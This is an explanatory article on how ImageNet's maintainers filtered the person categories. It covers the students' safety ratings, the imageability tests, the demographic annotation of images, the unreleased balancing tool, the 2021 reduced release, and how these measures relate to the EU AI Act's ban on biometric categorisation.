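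## Sorting labels into offensive, sensitive and safe

Twelve graduate students from one university department decided which of ImageNet's labels for people were unfit to keep. According to Yang and colleagues, they came from four countries, included men and women, and belonged to "a handful of racial groups". The students judged the categories from their words and glosses, without the pictures, whereas the workers who voted on pictures in 2009 had no way to object to a category.

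### The students' instructions

Each student received a spreadsheet with one synset per row, showing its number, words and gloss. In the last column, the student typed 2 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 0 for offensive.

A label was offensive if it was insulting in itself, like a racial slur or a profanity. It was sensitive if it could cause offence "if applied inappropriately". The team gave examples of four kinds of sensitive label:

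- culture, race, ethnicity or nationality, such as "Russian" and "Asian"
- politics or religion, such as "Republican" and "Christian"
- sex, gender or sexual orientation, such as "Woman" and "Transgender"
- words with negative connotations, such as "thief", "underling" and "plutocrat"

For the last kind, students had to ask whether they would mind if someone applied the label to them.

The students also had to read each gloss, because a word can be harmless in one sense and rude in another. "Lightweight" can mean a wrestler in a certain weight class or a person of little significance, and only the first sense is safe. The students were told to ignore whether a photograph could show what the label described, which helps explain why "policyholder" was marked safe.

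The team wanted "100% precision" in the safe list, meaning that it should contain no sensitive or offensive labels. It set no target for the opposite error, deleting a harmless label. A student who couldn't decide had to mark the label sensitive or offensive, and any reason against including a label was enough to exclude it. The team had filled the rating column in advance with zeros, which meant "offensive", so a label that a student overlooked would keep that rating.

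This caution makes sense because a missed slur can end up as a label on someone's photograph, while wrongly deleting "piano maker" only removes one category from the dataset.

### Why the team didn't use a scale

Researchers who study swearing usually ask people to rate words on a scale, for example from 1 to 10. Yang and colleagues decided against this because they meant to delete every label that might be inappropriate, no matter how offensive it was. In effect, they merged every rating above the lowest into "unsafe".

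A scale would also have needed a cut-off, and averages can hide a minority's objection. Suppose eleven people rate a word 1 for offensiveness and the twelfth, the only member of the group it insults, rates it 10. The average is 1.75, so the word looks harmless. Under the team's rule, one objection would be enough to remove it.

But that only works if the twelfth person sees the word. The team doesn't report how many students rated each label or how often they agreed. The instructions refer to "your given sheet", which suggests that the students divided the labels among themselves. If only one student rated each label, each student had 236 to rate, and whether a label was kept could depend on which student rated it.

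The team cites research by Kristy Beers Fägersten, who showed people swear words both within a short dialogue and on their own. She found that their ratings depended heavily on the dialogue and on the participants' gender and race. The team also cites Jean-Marc Dewaele, who found that ratings depend on how well the rater knows the language. These findings give some reason to worry about the students' ratings, because the students saw the labels without any context and the team doesn't say how many were native speakers of English.

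### How many labels failed

The students rated 1,593 of the 2,832 labels (56%) unsafe. Those labels covered 51% of the images in the person subtree.

| Rating | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | about 438 | not published |
| Sensitive | about 1,155 | not published |
| Unsafe (both together) | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe | 1,239 | 577,244 |

You can work out how many of the unsafe labels were offensive and how many were sensitive from the maintainers' post of September 2019, though the paper doesn't give the split. In the post, Yang and colleagues mention 2,394 labels that the students had marked safe or sensitive, which leaves 438 offensive labels out of 2,832. Subtracting those from the 1,593 unsafe labels leaves 1,155 sensitive ones, or about 73% of the total unsafe labels.

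This arithmetic depends on the post and the paper counting labels the same way. News reports from that week support this assumption. Ruiz gives exactly these two figures, while Johnson gives 437 and 1,156.

By the students' ratings, nearly three in four of the unsafe labels weren't slurs or insults in themselves. That share is approximate because the maintainers defined the two classes inconsistently. In the instructions, they classed words with negative connotations, such as "underling", as sensitive, but in the post they counted negative descriptions of people, such as "racist", as offensive. Most people would therefore probably consider some of the 1,155 sensitive labels insults. Some of the 438 offensive labels may be harmless ones that a student skipped.

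The distinction between offensive and sensitive labels mattered little, since the team planned to delete both. The paper's appendix lists all 1,593 under the heading "Offensive synsets".

### What the students counted as sensitive

The paper's examples of sensitive labels include "Anglo-Saxon", "Zen Buddhist", "theist", "separatist", "crossover voter", "orphan" and "taxi dancer" (a woman whom customers pay to dance with them).

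None of these labels is a slur, but they can still harm the people they are applied to. Labeling a child's photograph "orphan" implies that her parents are dead, and labeling a stranger "separatist" attributes political views to him that could put him in danger in some countries. Dataset builders can't know who will use such labels or on whom, so there is a good case for leaving them out.

The instructions also reflect particular values. Most of their examples concern traits that discrimination law often protects, such as race, religion and sex, and "Republican" suggests that the team had American politics in mind. The instructions don't mention illness or disability. Luccioni and Crawford list "epileptic" and "amoralist" among the labels that the maintainers later removed for being too hard to picture. The maintainers applied that test only to labels the students had rated safe. If Luccioni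 and Crawford have the reason right, the students rated both labels safe, although they rejected "crossover voter". The safe list would then have fallen short of 100% precision, because at least "amoralist" has the kind of negative connotation that the instructions warned about.

The students were also inconsistent about labels for women. The instructions classed "Woman" as sensitive because it sorts people by sex, but "daughter" and "sister" passed as safe, although they do the same. "Washerwoman" and "taxi dancer" both name low-paid jobs usually done by women, but Luccioni and Crawford found "washerwoman" among the labels that passed both filters, while "taxi dancer" failed. Perhaps the students thought dancing with strangers for money was less respectable than washing clothes.

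Luccioni and Crawford object that the maintainers never define safety, so it is hard to know for whom a label is supposed to be safe. They are only partly right, because the instructions explain at some length what makes a label unsafe, and every other label counts as safe. But the test for negative words was whether "you" would dislike the label, and "you" meant a graduate student at a research university. A woman who washes clothes for a living might have answered differently about "washerwoman".

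The students judged words, so a label marked safe could still have pornographic pictures under it, as Luccioni and Crawford found with "model". Luccioni and Crawford also mistakenly describe the students as judging images.

### What disappears with the sensitive labels

If the students followed their instructions, the safe list includes labels for daughters, beekeepers and the Queen of England, but none for Christians, Russians or transgender people. The excluded labels also include "Anglo-Saxon," so they don't only name minorities. But the appendix puts ordinary names for groups of people on the same list as slurs against them. Many people in those groups would object to having the name of their religion or nationality called unsafe.

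The maintainers planned to delete the pictures along with the labels, which affects people who use ImageNet only for pretraining. Buddhists and Russians can still appear under "trumpeter" or "skier", but pictures of religious or national dress may have been concentrated in the deleted categories. The remaining pictures might therefore give a model fewer examples of such clothing. The maintainers don't report testing this.

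Excluding the sensitive labels loses very little for classification, because few of them easily call up a mental picture. In their September 2019 post, Yang and colleagues report how easily each safe or sensitive label did so, on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 2,394 labels, 219 scored above 4. In the paper, 158 of the 1,239 safe labels scored 4 or more. If both documents use the same scores, about 61 sensitive labels, or roughly 5% of them, scored above 4. The true number could be a little higher, because the paper's count may include safe labels that scored exactly 4.

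The other 95% would have failed the second filter anyway. The team could therefore have justified removing most sensitive labels more simply, by saying that a photograph can't show whether someone is, for example, a theist. That reason doesn't imply that being a theist is offensive.

It wouldn't cover the remaining 61 or so labels. The team doesn't name them in the paper, but they probably include some that people find easy to picture because of a stereotype. For those, the risk of offence is a better reason to delete them than the difficulty of picturing them.

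### The limits of "safe", and the missing report button

Whether a program should apply a label to someone depends on the purpose, even when Yang and colleagues class the label as "safe". Their example is "swimmer", which a pool operator might have good reason to use in a safety system. An employer could use the same label to check the holiday photographs of someone on sick leave, which the students couldn't have ruled out by rating the word.

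The maintainers called the 1,239 labels only "temporarily" safe. Because words can become offensive over time, they promised to update ImageNet's website so that users could report other labels as unsafe. This would have partly made up for having only twelve raters, since anyone who knew a word was an insult could have told the team.

The promise still stood in 2020, when Sharlach (2020) wrote in *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets*, an article from Princeton's engineering school, that the team would soon re-release ImageNet and ask other researchers for feedback. *ImageNet Gets a Makeover*, an article on the education company DeepLearning.AI's website, describes a planned button for reporting offensive images or labels. According to the article, which cites *Wired*, the researchers were also working out how to respond to the reports.

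There is no sign that the team ever released the button. When ImageNet announced its redesigned website in March 2021, it said the team had removed "tangential or outdated functions" to focus the site on downloads, and it didn't mention a way to report labels. In 2026, the page about the filtering project offered only the paper, its citation and the 2019 post, and the latest news item on ImageNet's home page was still the 2021 update. The button may have existed briefly before the redesign, but none of these pages describes it as a working feature.

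The maintainers had criticised WordNet for its "stagnant" vocabulary, but without a reporting tool or another round of ratings, their own list of safe words still depends on judgments that twelve students made in or before 2019.

### A rule about use: the EU's ban

The European Union's AI Act also covers some of these traits, but it restricts what people do with a system. *Article 5* (2024), paragraph 1(g), bans selling or using a system that categorises individual people from biometric data, such as their faces or fingerprints, to infer certain traits, or putting one into service for that purpose.

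The traits in this clause overlap with the students' instructions, but the two lists aren't the same.

| Trait | Students' instructions | Article 5(1)(g) |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Sensitive | Banned |
| Nationality | Sensitive | Not named |
| Political opinions | Sensitive | Banned |
| Trade union membership | Not named | Banned |
| Religious beliefs | Sensitive | Banned |
| Sexual orientation | Sensitive | Banned |
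| Sex or gender | Sensitive | Not named |
| Criminality, as in "thief" | Sensitive | Not named |

The ban covers systems that filtering ImageNet can't prevent. A company could pretrain a model on ImageNet, then use its own labelled photographs to teach the model to guess people's religion from their faces. Deleting "Zen Buddhist" from ImageNet wouldn't stop this, but the company couldn't lawfully sell the system in the EU. A tool like ImageNet Roulette, which put racial terms on the faces it detected, also looks close to what the clause forbids.

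The filter covers other cases that the clause misses. The clause wouldn't cover a program that labelled a stranger's face "loser", because being a loser isn't one of the listed traits. It probably also wouldn't cover a program that guessed someone was a Buddhist from his robes, since robes aren't part of his body.

The clause exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of images. The Act's explanatory text gives the example of sorting pictures by hair or eye colour (*Recital 30*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy). So the Act probably wouldn't have required ImageNet's builders to delete the label "Zen Buddhist", provided they had acquired the pictures lawfully. Whether they had is uncertain, since they never asked the people shown.

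The exception also covers "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". On its own, that wording could give the police considerable freedom, but the recital mentions law enforcement only as one place where people might use sorting by hair or eye colour. There is no exception for consent, so a volunteer's agreement wouldn't make it lawful to infer his religion from his face.

The ban is in force, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities have been able to enforce the Act's prohibitions since 2 August 2025, six months after they began to apply. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* added two prohibitions to the Act's original eight.

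Unlike ImageNet's list of unsafe labels, the EU's list of banned practices has a review procedure. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), sent to the Parliament and Council in May, deals with whether the list needs review.

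## Testing which labels a picture can show, and who appears under them

The maintainers had told the twelve students to ignore whether a photograph could show what a label described, so "policyholder", "demographer" and "great-niece" all passed as safe. Yang and colleagues therefore tested the 1,239 safe labels again, asking people how easily they could picture each one. Only 158 scored high enough. The team then recorded the gender, skin colour and age of people in the pictures under those labels, and designed a tool to even out the numbers in each group.

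### A measure from psychology

Psychologists call this measure imageability. In 1968 Allan Paivio and two colleagues asked people to rate 925 nouns by how easily each one called up a mental image. To explain why people understand concrete words such as "apple" faster than abstract ones such as "fact", Paivio proposed that the mind has one system for language and another for images, and that a concrete word activates both.

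*Measuring inconsistencies can lead you forward* (Dellantonio, Mulatti and colleagues, 2014) quotes his instructions, which told raters to give a high rating to any noun that quickly aroused "a mental picture, or sound, or other sensory experience". They rated each noun from 1 to 7, and its score was the average of those ratings.

Paivio's team compared these scores with ratings for concreteness, which measure how far the senses can perceive what a word refers to. The correlation was 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The main exceptions were words for emotions, which people found easy to imagine even though emotions can't be seen or touched. Dellantonio and colleagues think that raters were counting bodily feelings as well as things they could see. The article *Imageability* also concludes that these words call up emotional arousal rather than an object. So a high score doesn't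 guarantee that there is anything to photograph.

Concreteness would have been even less useful for ImageNet than imageability, which can at least distinguish "hypocrite" from "skier". Under the standard instructions, which Dellantonio and colleagues also quote, raters should give a high concreteness score to any word that refers to "objects, material or persons", so the two words are equally concrete.

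### How the maintainers asked the question

Yang and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to rate how easy it was to form an image of each synset "in your mind", from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Each worker saw a list of synsets with their synonyms and glosses. This wording left out the sounds and other sensations that Paivio had included. The instructions gave "police woman", "ballet dancer" and "swimmer" as examples of a 5, and "liar", "perfectionist" and "atheist" as examples of a 1.

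"Professor" was the example of something in between, because professors share some features but can also look very different from one another. This differs slightly from Paivio's test. You can probably picture a professor at once, but the maintainers wanted workers to lower the score because many professors won't look like the one you pictured. If workers had reasoned this way about every label, their ratings would have come close to measuring what a photograph can show, but some of the scores suggest that they didn't.

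To catch careless workers, the team used 20 control labels. The right answer was 5 for ten of them, including "nurse", "bride" and "fighter pilot", and 1 for the other ten, including "agnostic", "delegate" and "namer". The team then calculated each worker's root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the worker's answers and the right ones. It discarded all ratings from any worker whose error was 2.0 or more.

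The table shows how four imaginary workers would do if they answered all 20 questions.

| Answers | Error | Ratings kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for every easy label and 2 for every hard one | 1.0 | Yes |
| Four answers at the wrong end of the scale, the rest right | 1.8 | Yes |
| 3 throughout | 2.0 | No |
| 5 throughout | 2.8 | No |

A worker who always gives the middle answer, 3, is off by 2 every time. Each squared error is 4, so the average is 4 and its square root is 2.0, which is just high enough for the cut-off to exclude that worker.

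One of the ten hard control labels was "theist", which shouldn't have been in a test of safe labels because the students had rated it sensitive. The team probably chose the control labels for an earlier round. In their September 2019 post, Yang and colleagues report a median score of 2.36 for the sensitive and safe labels together. The median for the safe labels alone was 2.60, so people generally found the sensitive ones harder to picture.

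### When to stop asking

Workers disagreed more about some labels than others, so the team let the number of ratings vary. Once a label had at least four ratings, the software set aside the latest three and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the rest. The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically lie from their mean. If the latest three were all within one standard deviation of that mean, the software stopped collecting ratings and used the average of all of them as the label's score. Otherwise it collected more and checked again.

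Suppose a label's first four ratings are 3, 4, 4 and 5. Their mean is 4. Two ratings equal the mean and two are 1 away from it, so the average squared distance is 0.5 and the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.7. For the software to stop after seven ratings, the next three must all lie between 3.3 and 4.7. Workers could only give whole numbers, so all three must be 4s. The label's score is then exactly 4.0, which is just enough to keep it.

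One different answer could change the outcome. If the seventh worker had said 3, that rating would have been out of range and the software would have kept collecting ratings. Three more 4s would then have satisfied the rule, but the ten ratings would have averaged 3.9, and the label would have failed.

Four identical ratings are enough to satisfy the stopping rule, because the first rating alone has a standard deviation of zero and the next three match it exactly. "Bridegroom" had a perfect score of 5.0, which came from four people if the software checked the rule after every rating.

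The average label got 8.8 ratings, and 72% of labels needed no more than ten. At least one comparable psychology study used more. *It's All in the Interaction*, which is about the words children learn first, had 30 Mechanical Turk workers each rate half of its list, or about 15 ratings per word. With an average of fewer than nine ratings, whether a label near the cut-off passed depended partly on which workers rated it.

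### Which labels passed

These are some of the scores that Yang and colleagues report, with the cut-off at 4.

| Label | Score | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter | 5.0 | Yes |
| Rock star | 4.86 | Yes |
| Sister | 4.6 | Yes |
| Skier | 4.50 | Yes |
| Cashier | 4.20 | Yes |
| Bookworm | 3.77 | No |
| Peasant | 3.36 | No |
| Job candidate | 2.64 | No |
| Cotter | 1.70 | No |
| Hobbyist | 1.20 | No |

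The team set the cutoff at 4 after looking through the results, and left other researchers free to change it. The 158 labels that passed had 133,697 images, or about 846 per label, while the 1,081 that failed had 443,547, or about 410 per label. ImageNet's builders had required more agreement on pictures in difficult categories, which may explain some of the difference. Search engines probably also return more pictures of rock stars than of hobbyists.

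Most of the scores are sensible, but "daughter" shouldn't have a 5.0, because nothing about a woman's appearance shows that she is a daughter. Yang and colleagues suggest that workers thought of their own daughters and sisters. The low score for "great-niece" fits this explanation, because a great-niece is no harder to recognize from a picture than a daughter, but fewer people have a particular one in mind. Every girl or woman is somebody's daughter, so the label is never wrong in that sense, but then it conveys only her sex.

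"Cotter", by contrast, scored too low. A cotter is a peasant in the Scottish Highlands and ought to be at least as easy to picture as a peasant in general, but "cotter" scored lower because few workers knew the word. Earlier research had also found that people give unfamiliar words low imageability ratings. Yang and colleagues answer that workers are more likely to choose the wrong pictures for a word they don't know, so dropping such words should make the dataset more accurate. That's a fair reason to drop "cotter", though it is unrelated to whether a photograph can show one.

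"Folk dancer" failed too, although "ballet dancer" was one of the team's examples of an easy label and folk dancers often wear equally distinctive costumes. Perhaps workers lowered the score because folk dancers look so different from one country to another, as they had learned to do from the example of the professor.

### Picturing someone and recognising someone

Workers who rate imageability judge how easily a word brings a picture to mind, while people who label photographs must find the word that fits a picture. Both tasks are easy for "skier". A daughter is also easy to imagine, but you can't identify one in a photograph unless you know the family.

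Besides keeping a label that a photograph can't show, the filter dropped "conversational partner", which a photograph can show. The label scored only 1.8 because the phrase doesn't bring any typical image to mind. But people can see that two people in a photograph are talking, and Yang and colleagues found that ImageNet's workers had labelled such pictures correctly.

A high score can also come from a stereotype. A worker who imagines a white man in a dark suit will find "bridegroom" very easy to picture, but may not recognise a groom at a Hindu wedding. Yang and colleagues concede that people's images of bridegrooms are highly biased by culture, and question whether ImageNet should keep the category.

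ImageNet's maintainers also admit that "the ease to characterize using images" would have suited their purpose better. They used imageability as a stand-in because psychologists accept it and have well-tested ways of measuring it. Luccioni and Crawford object that the concept doesn't fit the task. The maintainers could have tested the labels more directly, for example by showing workers photographs of known philanthropists mixed with photographs of other people and counting how often the workers told them apart. But that would have required reliable facts about the people in the pictures, which ImageNet has never had.

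Imageability worked reasonably well as a low-effort substitute. It removed hundreds of indefensible labels like "policyholder", and little is lost if it also removed "conversational partner". Keeping labels for family relations was a more serious mistake, since nobody can check them against a picture.

### What a classifier could learn

The maintainers also wanted to know whether a label's imageability affected how well a program could learn it. They thought labels that are easy to picture might be easier to learn because they describe something visible. Alternatively, labels that are hard to picture might be easier to learn, because search engines and workers had filled those categories with narrow stereotypes that a program would learn quickly.

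For the experiment, the researchers took 143 safe categories, none of which contained another, with at least 1,000 images each. They drew 1,000 images at random from each category and used 700 for training, 100 for checking progress and 200 for the final test. They trained ResNet34, a standard neural network with 34 layers, from scratch on the training images alone.

Its answer matched the recorded label 55.9% of the time. The match rate was 63.8% for categories that scored 4 or more for imageability and 53.0% for the others. For these averages to hold, about 38 of the 143 categories must have scored 4 or more.

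The correlation between a category's imageability and the program's accuracy on it was weak (r = 0.23). Squaring r shows that imageability is associated with only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The p-value was 0.0048, which means that if there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance in about one experiment in 200. The relationship is therefore probably real, but how easily people can picture a label is a poor predictor of how well a program will learn it.

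Yang and colleagues looked more closely at four categories.

| Category | Imageability | Accuracy | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black belt | 4.4 | 92% | The pictures look alike and differ from those in other categories |
| Conversational partner | 1.8 | 20.5% | The pictures of groups talking are too varied |
| Bridegroom | 5.0 | 40% | The program confused it with another category called "bridegroom", and the pictures are varied |
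| Ancient | 2.5 | 89% | Many of the pictures show ancient objects |

WordNet has two synsets for "bridegroom", one for a man who has recently married and one for a man taking part in his own wedding. A photograph of a groom at the altar fits both, but the test accepted only the synset the picture came from. A program that recognised every groom would still have to guess between the two, and would be right about half the time. Yang and colleagues think this confusion was the main reason for the low accuracy, although the pictures also varied widely in composition.

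"Ancient", the category for people who lived in ancient times, shows how a program can do well on a label that makes no sense. The category's pictures contained artefacts, while the other 142 categories were for people one might photograph, so the program only needed to notice unusual objects and colours. The test pictures came from the same collection, so whenever the program labelled an artefact "Ancient", the test counted it as correct.

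Both possibilities were partly right. Visible labels were somewhat easier to learn, but the program also did far better than guessing on the other labels. It did so for "Ancient" without learning what the label meant. Using accuracy to decide which categories are sound would keep "Ancient" in ImageNet and remove "bridegroom".

### Who is in the pictures

Of the 158 labels that passed both filters, 139 had at least 100 images. Yang and colleagues drew 100 at random from each, 13,900 in all, and asked Mechanical Turk workers to record who was in them.

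To choose what to record, the team went through the traits covered by American anti-discrimination law, such as race, religion, disability, age and family status. It decided that, of the traits on its list, a picture could show only gender, skin colour and age. The team evidently thought that a photograph can't show family status, which seems inconsistent with the imageability test, where "mother", "daughter" and "sister" had all passed.

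Workers could mark gender as male, female or unsure. "Unsure" was for people whose gender they couldn't tell and people whose appearance fit neither of the other options. For skin colour, the team started from the individual typology angle, which dermatologists calculate from skin measurements and divide into six groups. The team merged these into light, medium and dark, and gave workers example pictures to compare. The age groups were under 18, 18 to 40, 40 to 65, and over 65.

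Each worker first clicked on the faces of everyone who looked like a member of the category, such as an ex-president, and then recorded the three traits. The team had tried using software to find the people but decided against it because a face detector could miss people from some groups more often than others, which would make the counts wrong.

This task also included control questions. The team scored each answer to them by comparing the worker's list of traits with its own, dividing the number of traits on both lists by the number on at least one. Suppose a picture shows a Black woman and a white girl. The full list is dark, light, female, adult and child. A worker who takes the girl for an adult leaves out "child", so four of the five traits match and the worker scores 0.8. The team excluded anyone who averaged less than 0.5. For the other pictures, it accepted a trait once at least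 two workers, and at least half of those who had seen the picture, agreed on it. For 70.8% of the images, two workers were enough.

Women were underrepresented overall, although some categories consisted mostly of women. On average, only 6.2% of a category's images showed someone whom workers marked as dark-skinned. The categories far above that average mostly fit stereotypes, such as "rapper" (66.4%) and "basketball player" (34.5%). "First lady" reached 51.9% because most of its pictures were of Michelle Obama, who was first lady while the builders were collecting images. The other 136 categories averaged about 5.2%.

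Luccioni and Crawford write that "rapper" contains only images of Black men, which seems inconsistent with the 66.4% figure. Yang's workers recorded skin tone rather than race, so they could have marked a Black man with lighter skin as "medium", which may explain part of the difference. Luccioni and Crawford may also have been describing a general impression rather than a count. Either way, a program trained on these pictures could easily learn to associate the word with dark skin.

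Dulhanty and Wong (2019), in *Auditing ImageNet*, used software instead of workers to study the whole person subtree, including the labels that the maintainers rejected. They ran a face detector on about 1.18 million images, then used a second program to estimate each person's age and gender. The second program classified 31.11% of the people as female and 4.47% as 60 or older.

Dulhanty and Wong also tested the gender program on photographs of members of parliament from several countries. It classified every man correctly but only 69% of the darker-skinned women, the kind of error Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid by using people. But such errors can't explain why there were so few women. If the program made mistakes at the rates measured on the two test sets, the true share of women would still be about 31% or 37%, depending on the set.

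Their list of the most lopsided categories includes "agnostic", in which the program classed every face as male. Yang and colleagues had used "agnostic" as a control label because it was obviously impossible to picture, yet the category contained pictures, apparently all of men. "Bombshell" was at the other extreme, with 100% women.

### Sorting people in order to count them

To find out how many women or dark-skinned people were in the pictures, the maintainers had to have strangers sort people by gender and skin colour. They had just told the students to treat labels that classify people this way, such as "Woman", as sensitive. Crawford and Paglen had criticised IBM for similarly having workers guess people's age and gender to build a more diverse set of faces.

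The maintainers can reasonably defend using categories, because nobody can show that a collection leaves groups of people out without counting people by category. They also said openly that they were recording how people looked to others, not how people saw themselves. But the control questions can't show whether the workers were right about anyone, because the correct answers were the team's own judgments from the same kind of picture. Agreement between workers can't show this either.

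Yang and colleagues kept the workers' answers for individual pictures private. They argue that some answers were bound to be wrong despite their checks, and that a mistake about someone's gender, skin colour or age could distress the person in the photograph. They acknowledge that withholding the answers limits research. Other researchers could have used them to measure whether a classifier made more errors on women than on men, or on dark skin than on light. To do that on ImageNet, someone would have to repeat the work.

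### The balancing tool

The maintainers proposed a website where users could choose a trait and a target, such as equal numbers of men and women. It would then remove pictures from the larger group until the numbers matched. The team had considered adding pictures of the smaller group, but it would have had to find them with the same biased search engines.

Suppose a category has 80 pictures of men and 20 of women, and a user asks for equal numbers. The tool keeps only 90% of the smaller group, which is 18 pictures of women, and 18 pictures of men to match. The user gets 36 of the 100 pictures.

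The tool discards two pictures of women to protect privacy. If it kept all 20, anyone who compared the balanced set with the original would know that workers had marked every person in the missing pictures as male. With two women missing as well, nobody can be sure about a particular picture. The protection is still weak, because 62 of the 64 missing pictures are of men, so someone who guessed "male" every time would be right 97% of the time. It would work a little better for a category with 60 men and 40 women, where the tool would drop 24 men and 4 women and the same guess would be right 86% of the time. As further safeguards, the maintainers prevented users from requesting pictures of only one group and required each group to have at least ten pictures.

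The maintainers let users choose the target proportions. Sharlach gives the example of "programmer", where women may be about 10% of the people pictured but are about 20% of programmers in the United States. If the category had 900 pictures of men and 100 of women, the tool would keep 90 of the pictures of women. It would also keep 360 pictures of men for a user who wanted to match the American workforce, or 90 for a user who wanted an even split. Kaiyu Yang told Sharlach that the team didn't want to say which was correct, partly because the right proportions differ around the world.

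The team estimated that it could offer equal numbers of men and women for 131 categories, equal numbers of the three skin colours for 117, and equal numbers of the three adult age groups for 81. Users could balance only one trait at a time, because balancing two would leave too few pictures. Since the tool could only remove pictures, it couldn't make the remaining ones more varied, so most pictures in a balanced set of beekeepers would still show people standing next to bees.

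There is no sign that the tool was ever released. In September 2019 Yang and colleagues wrote that they were still building it and had annotated 13,900 images, about a tenth of those under the 158 labels. Sharlach reported in February 2020 that the team was still working on it. When ImageNet announced the updated dataset in March 2021, it described the removal of person categories and a version of the challenge subset with blurred faces, but did not mention a way to balance the pictures. In August 2026 Yang and colleagues' project page still had no link to a tool. Anyone who downloads the "programmer" images today presumably still gets about nine men for every woman.

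## What was removed, what stayed, and which copies are still used

The maintainers released the reduced dataset on 11 March 2021, almost 18 months after announcing it. They had taken the full dataset offline in January 2019 but had made no other change to it by September, when news reports gave the impression that the pictures were disappearing that week. In October 2019, Yang and colleagues added a note to their announcement promising the first updates by the end of the year, but they missed that date by more than a year. For about 26 months the official website offered no version of the full dataset, so anyone who needed one had to use an old download or an unofficial copy.

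In their paper, Yang and colleagues proposed deleting only the categories that the students had rated unsafe. They planned to keep those that workers found hard to picture, mark them in the dataset and advise researchers not to train on them. The counts show that they deleted both groups from the released version.

### How the counts add up

Luccioni and Crawford counted what each version contains. A photograph can be in more than one category, so they also counted the distinct images.

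| | Fall 2011 | Winter 2021 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 21,841 | 19,167 | 2,674 |
| Categories of person | 2,832 | 158 | 2,674 |
| Images | 14,197,087 | 13,153,500 | 1,043,587 |
| Distinct images | 12,845,700 | 11,861,470 | 984,230 |

The differences match the results of the two filters exactly. The students rated 1,593 categories unsafe, with 600,040 images, and another 1,081 categories, with 443,547 images, scored too low for imageability. Together, that is 2,674 categories and 1,043,587 images. The release therefore removed about 89% of the images in the person subtree and left 133,697.

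Such a close match suggests that the maintainers deleted whole categories and almost nothing else. In their October 2019 note, they also mentioned "addressing potentially questionable photos", but if they had removed many such photos from the categories they kept, the total would have fallen further. The total may have fallen by 35 more, because the maintainers' own count for the 2011 version is 35 higher than Luccioni and Crawford's.

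In its release notice, ImageNet gives the number of filtered categories as 2,702, which is 28 more than the filters' results show and would leave only 130. ImageNet doesn't explain the difference there. The maintainers may have included some synsets that never had pictures, or they may have made a mistake. The smaller number, 2,674, is more likely to be right, since it agrees with both the filters' results and the listing by Hugging Face, a company that hosts a copy of the new version and lists it as having 2,674 fewer classes than the old one.

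The update did not affect the challenge subset, because its three person categories had passed both filters. Most ImageNet users therefore saw no change, except that they could now choose a version with blurred faces.

### Pictures that outlived their labels

Luccioni and Crawford found that 25,593 images from the deleted categories are still in the dataset under other labels. By their counts, that is about one in forty of the distinct pictures in the deleted categories. The images came from 1,424 labels, more than half of those deleted. The maintainers had deleted categories rather than individual photographs, so a picture that was also in a remaining category stayed there.

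Many of these cases are harmless. Pictures once under both "songstress" and "singer", for example, are now only under "singer". But some pictures that were under both "cover girl" and "G-string" in 2011 are now only under "G-string", and some that were under both "lover" and "bosom" are now only under "bosom". In these cases, the release removed the label that describes a woman as a person and kept the one that names her underwear or a part of her body, which is hard to see as an improvement.

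Yang and colleagues had warned that people also appear in pictures outside the person subtree, such as those of pets, household objects and sports. In their 2019 post, they wrote that the problem was "likely (or at least hopefully)" smaller there. They didn't mention clothing or body parts, where a picture is more likely to be sexual.

To remove a photograph completely, the maintainers would have had to search the rest of the dataset for copies. A computer can easily find exact copies by comparing the files. But deleting every copy would also have removed good pictures of singers, so someone would have had to decide which of the 25,593 to keep.

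### The 158 categories that remain

Several of the remaining categories describe a relationship. Luccioni and Crawford list "friend", "stranger", "acquaintance", "junior" and "grandma", and ask, "A stranger to whom?" Almost everyone in ImageNet was a stranger to the workers who sorted the pictures, so the workers could have applied that label to nearly all the people shown.

These labels stayed because workers rated them as easy to picture. The maintainers explained the high score of "daughter" by saying that workers thought of their own daughters, and the same explanation could also apply to "friend". For "stranger", workers may have pictured any unfamiliar face. "Professor" also stayed, although the maintainers' instructions had used it as an example of a label that was only moderately easy to picture.

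Other categories overlap. The dataset still has "professor" and "assistant professor", and "tennis player" and "tennis pro". It has two categories called "captain", one for a pilot in charge of an airship and one for an army officer, and two called "runner". A classifier that must pick a single label will score lower on these for the same reason that it confused the two kinds of bridegroom. This is an ordinary technical fault that could occur just as easily with dog breeds.

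Luccioni and Crawford found that the "president" category contains only American presidents, such as George W. Bush, who have all since left office. ImageNet has a separate category for ex-presidents, so labels that were right when the builders collected the pictures are now wrong. Unlike a dog's breed, many labels for people are true only for a time.

The pictures are sometimes worse than the labels. Luccioni and Crawford found people under "sleeper" who were asleep on trains, in parks and in bed, and evidently didn't know they were being photographed, as well as some animals. They found newborn babies covered in blood and a close-up of a woman giving birth under "birth". They also found thousands of identifiable people, including children. The woman asleep on the plane has presumably lost the label "snob", but a photograph like hers would still fit correctly under "sleeper".

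Neither filter could have caught these pictures, because the students and the imageability workers saw only words. The maintainers also had workers look at some of the pictures to record gender, skin colour and age. Under "birth", the workers marked the gender as "unsure" for 58.2% of the images because so many showed newborns. But Yang and colleagues don't mention any way for a worker to report that a picture shouldn't be there.

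In their critique of the concept of safety, Luccioni and Crawford mistakenly credit the students' ratings with the whole fall from 2,832 categories to 158, although they describe both filters correctly earlier in the paper. The students' ratings alone would have left 1,239 categories. The mistake matters a little because it makes "friend" and "stranger" look like failures of the safety ratings. The students were right that neither word is offensive, and the imageability ratings should have removed them.

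### Automated essentialism

Luccioni and Crawford object to the whole practice of reading a person's identity from a picture, and they don't think better filters would fix the dataset. They call the practice automated essentialism, citing Scheuerman and colleagues for the term. They say it assumes that people have fixed, essential and visible attributes, which a central authority can use to define who they are.

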